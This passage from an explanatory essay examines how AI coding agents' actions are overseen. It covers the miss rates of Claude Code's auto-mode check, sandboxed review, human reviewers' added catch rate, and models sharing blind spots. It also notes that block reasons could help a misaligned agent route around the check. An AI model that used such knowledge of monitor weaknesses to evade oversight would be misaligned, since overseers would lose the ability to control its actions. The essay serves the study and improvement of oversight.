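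The model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files the agent has read, so a persuasive explanation can't influence the decision. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

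When the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue, so a false alarm usually results in one extra attempt. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If there is no user to ask, as in an automated job, it stops.

Anthropic also had an outside company, Apollo Research, test the check on synthetic cases designed to be difficult. The check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. On the cases Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. This is good evidence that the improvement extends beyond familiar examples. Anthropic warns that 7% is not the miss rate in ordinary use, where the bad actions are different. Anthropic also doesn't give the improved version's false-alarm rate, so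 some of the gain may have come from blocking more actions overall.

A check that reads only a command such as "python3 setup.py" can't tell what the command will do, any more than a user can, and better reasoning can't fix that. To address this, *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces Caper, a system that runs each command in a sealed environment and gives a model a summary of what the command did. Caper keeps the changes if the model approves and otherwise restores the earlier state.

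With Caper, 6.7% of 682 risky coding tasks ended in harm, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% with six existing systems. On a second set of tasks, where the danger was in a program that the command started, the rates were 7.8% for Caper and at least 35.3% for the others. Each task in this set also had a harmless version with an identical command, and Caper blocked 1% of these. Checks that relied on the command's text tended to treat both versions alike, so they provided almost no real review of these tasks.

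The comparison included auto mode, but with a different model making the decisions, so it doesn't measure Anthropic's product. Caper also can't undo anything that leaves the sealed environment, such as a sent message, so it cuts off network access. That rules out much of what people use agents for.

### What a person's second look adds

Anthropic's experiment with planted commands gives enough detail to work out what a human reviewer would add to the check. The table shows how each handled the 1,053 dangerous commands.

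| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The check alone stopped 937 commands, or 89.0%. If the tester could also stop commands, the total would rise by six to 943, or 89.6%, but every user would have to answer every prompt again.

The check would be much less effective if it only warned users and let them approve the command anyway. If users behaved like the testers, they would stop 137 commands, or 13%, and let through 800 that the check had caught. A warning would probably make people more careful than an ordinary prompt does, but nobody measured that here. This risk is a good reason to return a block to the agent first instead of offering the user a button to override it.

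The testers added little, mainly because they rarely refused anything, but also because they tended to miss the same commands as the check. They refused 14.6% of the commands that the check blocked and only 5.2% of those it missed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 missed commands instead of six. The mistakes probably overlapped because some commands looked more ordinary than others to both people and the model.

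In general, if the first layer has a catch rate of c and the second catches a share m of what the first one misses, the total is

c + (1 − c) × m.

How much a second reviewer adds depends on how many of the first check's misses they catch, not on their overall catch rate. After a check that catches 89% of bad actions, a person who catches 90% might add only one percentage point if they catch all the same ones, while a person who catches just 20% could add 11 points if those include everything the check missed. Someone choosing a second reviewer should look for different information or skills first, and a high overall catch rate second.

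Unlike the testers, who were reviewing someone else's project, users know what they meant. Most of the misses Anthropic examined depended on what the user had agreed to, so the person who gave the instruction may be well placed to catch them. The testers also had to find one dangerous command among many routine ones, whereas a person who saw only a few serious cases a day could expect some of them to be bad and spend longer on each. If that person caught 60% of the check's misses, about the share of unrequested actions that Yan's participants refused, the total caught would rise to about 96%.

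A person can catch the actions that the model's check misses only if they see them, but the check lets those actions through without human review. Users can address this by deciding in advance which kinds of action they want to see. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who reviews each action by hand when an agent is working on production systems, and engineers at two other companies who do so when an agent would communicate with other people. Anthropic chose which customers to interview, and none of them reported a catch rate. Yan's participants also did no better when they saw fewer prompts, so a short queue is at best a partial solution.

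### People judging AI output with AI help

Scalable oversight is difficult because of the volume of work, but also because a person with plenty of time may still be unable to tell whether an AI's answer is right. Researchers have tried giving people a model's help with difficult cases, with mixed results.

The most encouraging experiment is by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*. People and an AI system at Google DeepMind judged whether 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini model were accurate. The AI system was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority vote of several people 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the system was least confident, people did better, at 71.3% against the system's 60.5%. Using the people's votes for those sentences and the system's answers for the rest raised accuracy to 89.3%.

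The researchers then showed people parts of the system's work. Search results and quotations from web pages raised the combined accuracy to 91.3%. When people also saw the system's reasoning and verdict, they did better where the system was right but worse where it was wrong, so they gained nothing overall. This is relevant to OCBC's explanations, which list reasons for suspicion next to a high score. An explanation that sets out the facts and leaves the conclusion to the analyst might lower the yield but improve decisions.

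People stopped benefiting from this help as they improved. In a later round, an unaided person's average accuracy across all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer made a significant difference on the uncertain sentences, and showing the system's verdict with its reasoning and confidence made people less accurate. A company that tests its review process only once, with new staff, may therefore keep using help that has started to make reviewers less accurate.

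People added much less on other tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) collected answers from more than 420 people on questions from nine sources, including science, long documents and the detection of deception. On the eight sources used to test combined judgment, a model alone got 68.9% right. Passing uncertain questions to people raised that to 69.3%, too small a gain to distinguish from chance.

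People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfect way of choosing between their answers would have reached about 78% accuracy. The model's confidence did little to identify these questions, and on the deception tasks it didn't help at all. This matters because deceptive answers are among the things an overseer most needs to catch. However, the people were not experts, who might add more, and the model was GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025. A stronger model would leave fewer mistakes for people to find.

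Help can also increase confidence without improving judgment. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told people that a model was usually but not always right and asked them to judge its answers. None of the simple methods the researchers tried was better overall, though reading arguments for both possible answers helped when the model was wrong. In a second study, people who researched an answer online became more confident in it even when it was incorrect.

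A trial at Stanford comes closest to the conditions in an overloaded review office. The Los Angeles court receives up to 30,000 requests a year to rule for debt collectors because the person they sued hasn't responded. Its staff have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen requirements. In a sample of more than 90 requests, the court had rejected none on the grounds the researchers checked, although six had defects that should have prevented a judgment. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) had 66 law students review cases, half of them with recommendations from a model that quoted the relevant passages.

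The students with help were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster. They caught most of the model's mistakes but accepted some that students working alone would have avoided. For the most serious defects, the catch rate rose from 73% to 82% and the false-alarm rate fell from 18% to 9%, raising informativeness from 55 to 73 points. But only 11 of the reviews involved such a defect, so the higher catch rate comes from one extra catch. The evidence that help reduced needless rejections is much stronger than the evidence that it led students to catch more bad cases.

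The students had up to ten minutes per case and a checklist, so they worked in better conditions than the court's staff. The staff may soon have even less time, since Worledge and colleagues expect debt collectors to use AI to file more cases. As with suspicious activity reports, better tools for reading filings may only make up for filings becoming easier to write.

### Who reviews the reviewer

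A model that does the first review needs the same tests as a person. Planted tests are much easier to run on a model, because it doesn't learn to recognize the test items unless someone trains it on them, and a company can repeat the set after every update. The 300 bad items needed to rule out a miss rate above 1% would take an analyst weeks and a model minutes. The hard part is choosing items that resemble real failures. Claude Code's check did better on the planted commands in August than it had on real cases in March.

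*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) describes another way tests can mislead. Ten models judged actions or code, sometimes in a new conversation and sometimes in the one where they had just produced them. Models were more lenient in the second case. When a model rated its own code in a new conversation, a working solution had a 99% chance of scoring higher than a failed one. When it wrote and rated the code in the same response, the chance fell to 89%. Longer reasoning did not reliably help.

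A developer who tests such a model on a fixed set of examples written by others will miss this effect and overestimate how well the model supervises itself. The worst arrangement is simply asking an agent to review its own work. Anthropic's check avoids this by judging actions separately from the agent's conversation.

Models from different companies can share blind spots, so using another company's model may not provide an independent opinion. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. These figures overstate the problem, because when an unlikely event happens, even forecasters with nothing in common are wrong in the same direction if they sensibly gave it a low probability. Still, models trained on much of the same text probably make some of the same mistakes. Two checks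 that each miss 10% of bad actions would together miss 1% if their errors were unrelated, but 5% if half the actions missed by one were also missed by the other.

Shared blind spots can also distort the evidence. When Anthropic compared harm in manual and auto mode sessions, its safety systems chose the sessions and a model graded them. If those systems miss the same kind of harm as the check, the comparison will make the check look better than it is. People should therefore read some sessions that no system has flagged, because this is the only one of these methods that doesn't depend on a model to judge what looks dangerous.

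Analysts need practice to stay good at reviewing alerts. The fact-checkers in Jain's experiment improved as they did more of the work, and analysts who see only the alerts a model sends them get less practice. They may also forget what a normal customer looks like. A bank could have its analysts judge a small share of ordinary alerts without seeing the model's assessment, which would maintain their skills and show where they and the model disagree.

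### From banks to AI agents

How much of the banking record applies to AI agents depends on how the two kinds of review differ.

| | Bank alerts | AI agents' actions |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Analysts usually review after the money has moved, over days or weeks | A check or user decides in seconds, before the action runs |
| Reversibility | The bank can close the account but often can't recover the money | Users can undo many file edits, but not a sent message or a deleted only copy |
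| Ground truth | The bank rarely learns whether a customer was a criminal | Many failures become visible, but a quiet leak of data may not |
| Adversaries | Criminals try to avoid detection | Most failures are mistakes, but outsiders may try to misdirect the agent |
| Feedback | Investigators seldom reply | Users, software tests and logs can show what happened |

The arithmetic of base rates, successive filters and reviewers' time is the same whether the alerts concern payments or commands. The methods for detecting nominal review, such as planting tests and sampling unflagged items, also work the same way for both.

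Lessons about incentives from banks apply less well to agents, because banks tend to report alerts, whereas users tend to approve requests. Fines or warnings that made banks more selective about what they report would be the wrong remedy for users who already approve almost everything. Approval prompts also delay the user's work in a way that a bank's alerts don't, so the case for an automated first check is stronger for agents than for banks.

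The greatest advantage in overseeing agents is access to ground truth. A developer can run a command in a sealed copy of the project, observe the result and use thousands of such cases to test a check. A bank can't rerun a customer's year to find out whether the cash was legitimate. But Reid and colleagues call software an exception, because programs can verify its output and errors appear quickly. In legal work, a qualified person has to judge the result, and with a long-term plan there may be no right answer to compare it with. As agents take on more work of that kind, their overseers will be closer to the bank's position, knowing less about which decisions were wrong.

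Adversaries may be more dangerous when the check is on a coding agent. A launderer learns a bank's limits slowly and at some risk, while anyone can install a coding agent and study how its check responds. A weakness in a widely used check also affects all its users at once, whereas banks have different rules. The agent also receives the reason for every block, which helps a well-behaved agent find a safer route but would also help one trying to get around the check. Anthropic said in March that it was not seeing agents pursue goals of their own in practice. If that changes, the limit of three consecutive blocks offers some protection, provided the user reads the prompt that appears after the third.

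AI companies could face the same temptation as U.S. Bank, which stopped its below-threshold tests when it didn't want to pay to deal with what they found. A company that sells an agent also designs the check on that agent, chooses how often the check interrupts users and decides which test results to publish. Outside testers such as Apollo reduce that conflict of interest, but they would reduce it more if the company could not choose when they test or withhold their results.
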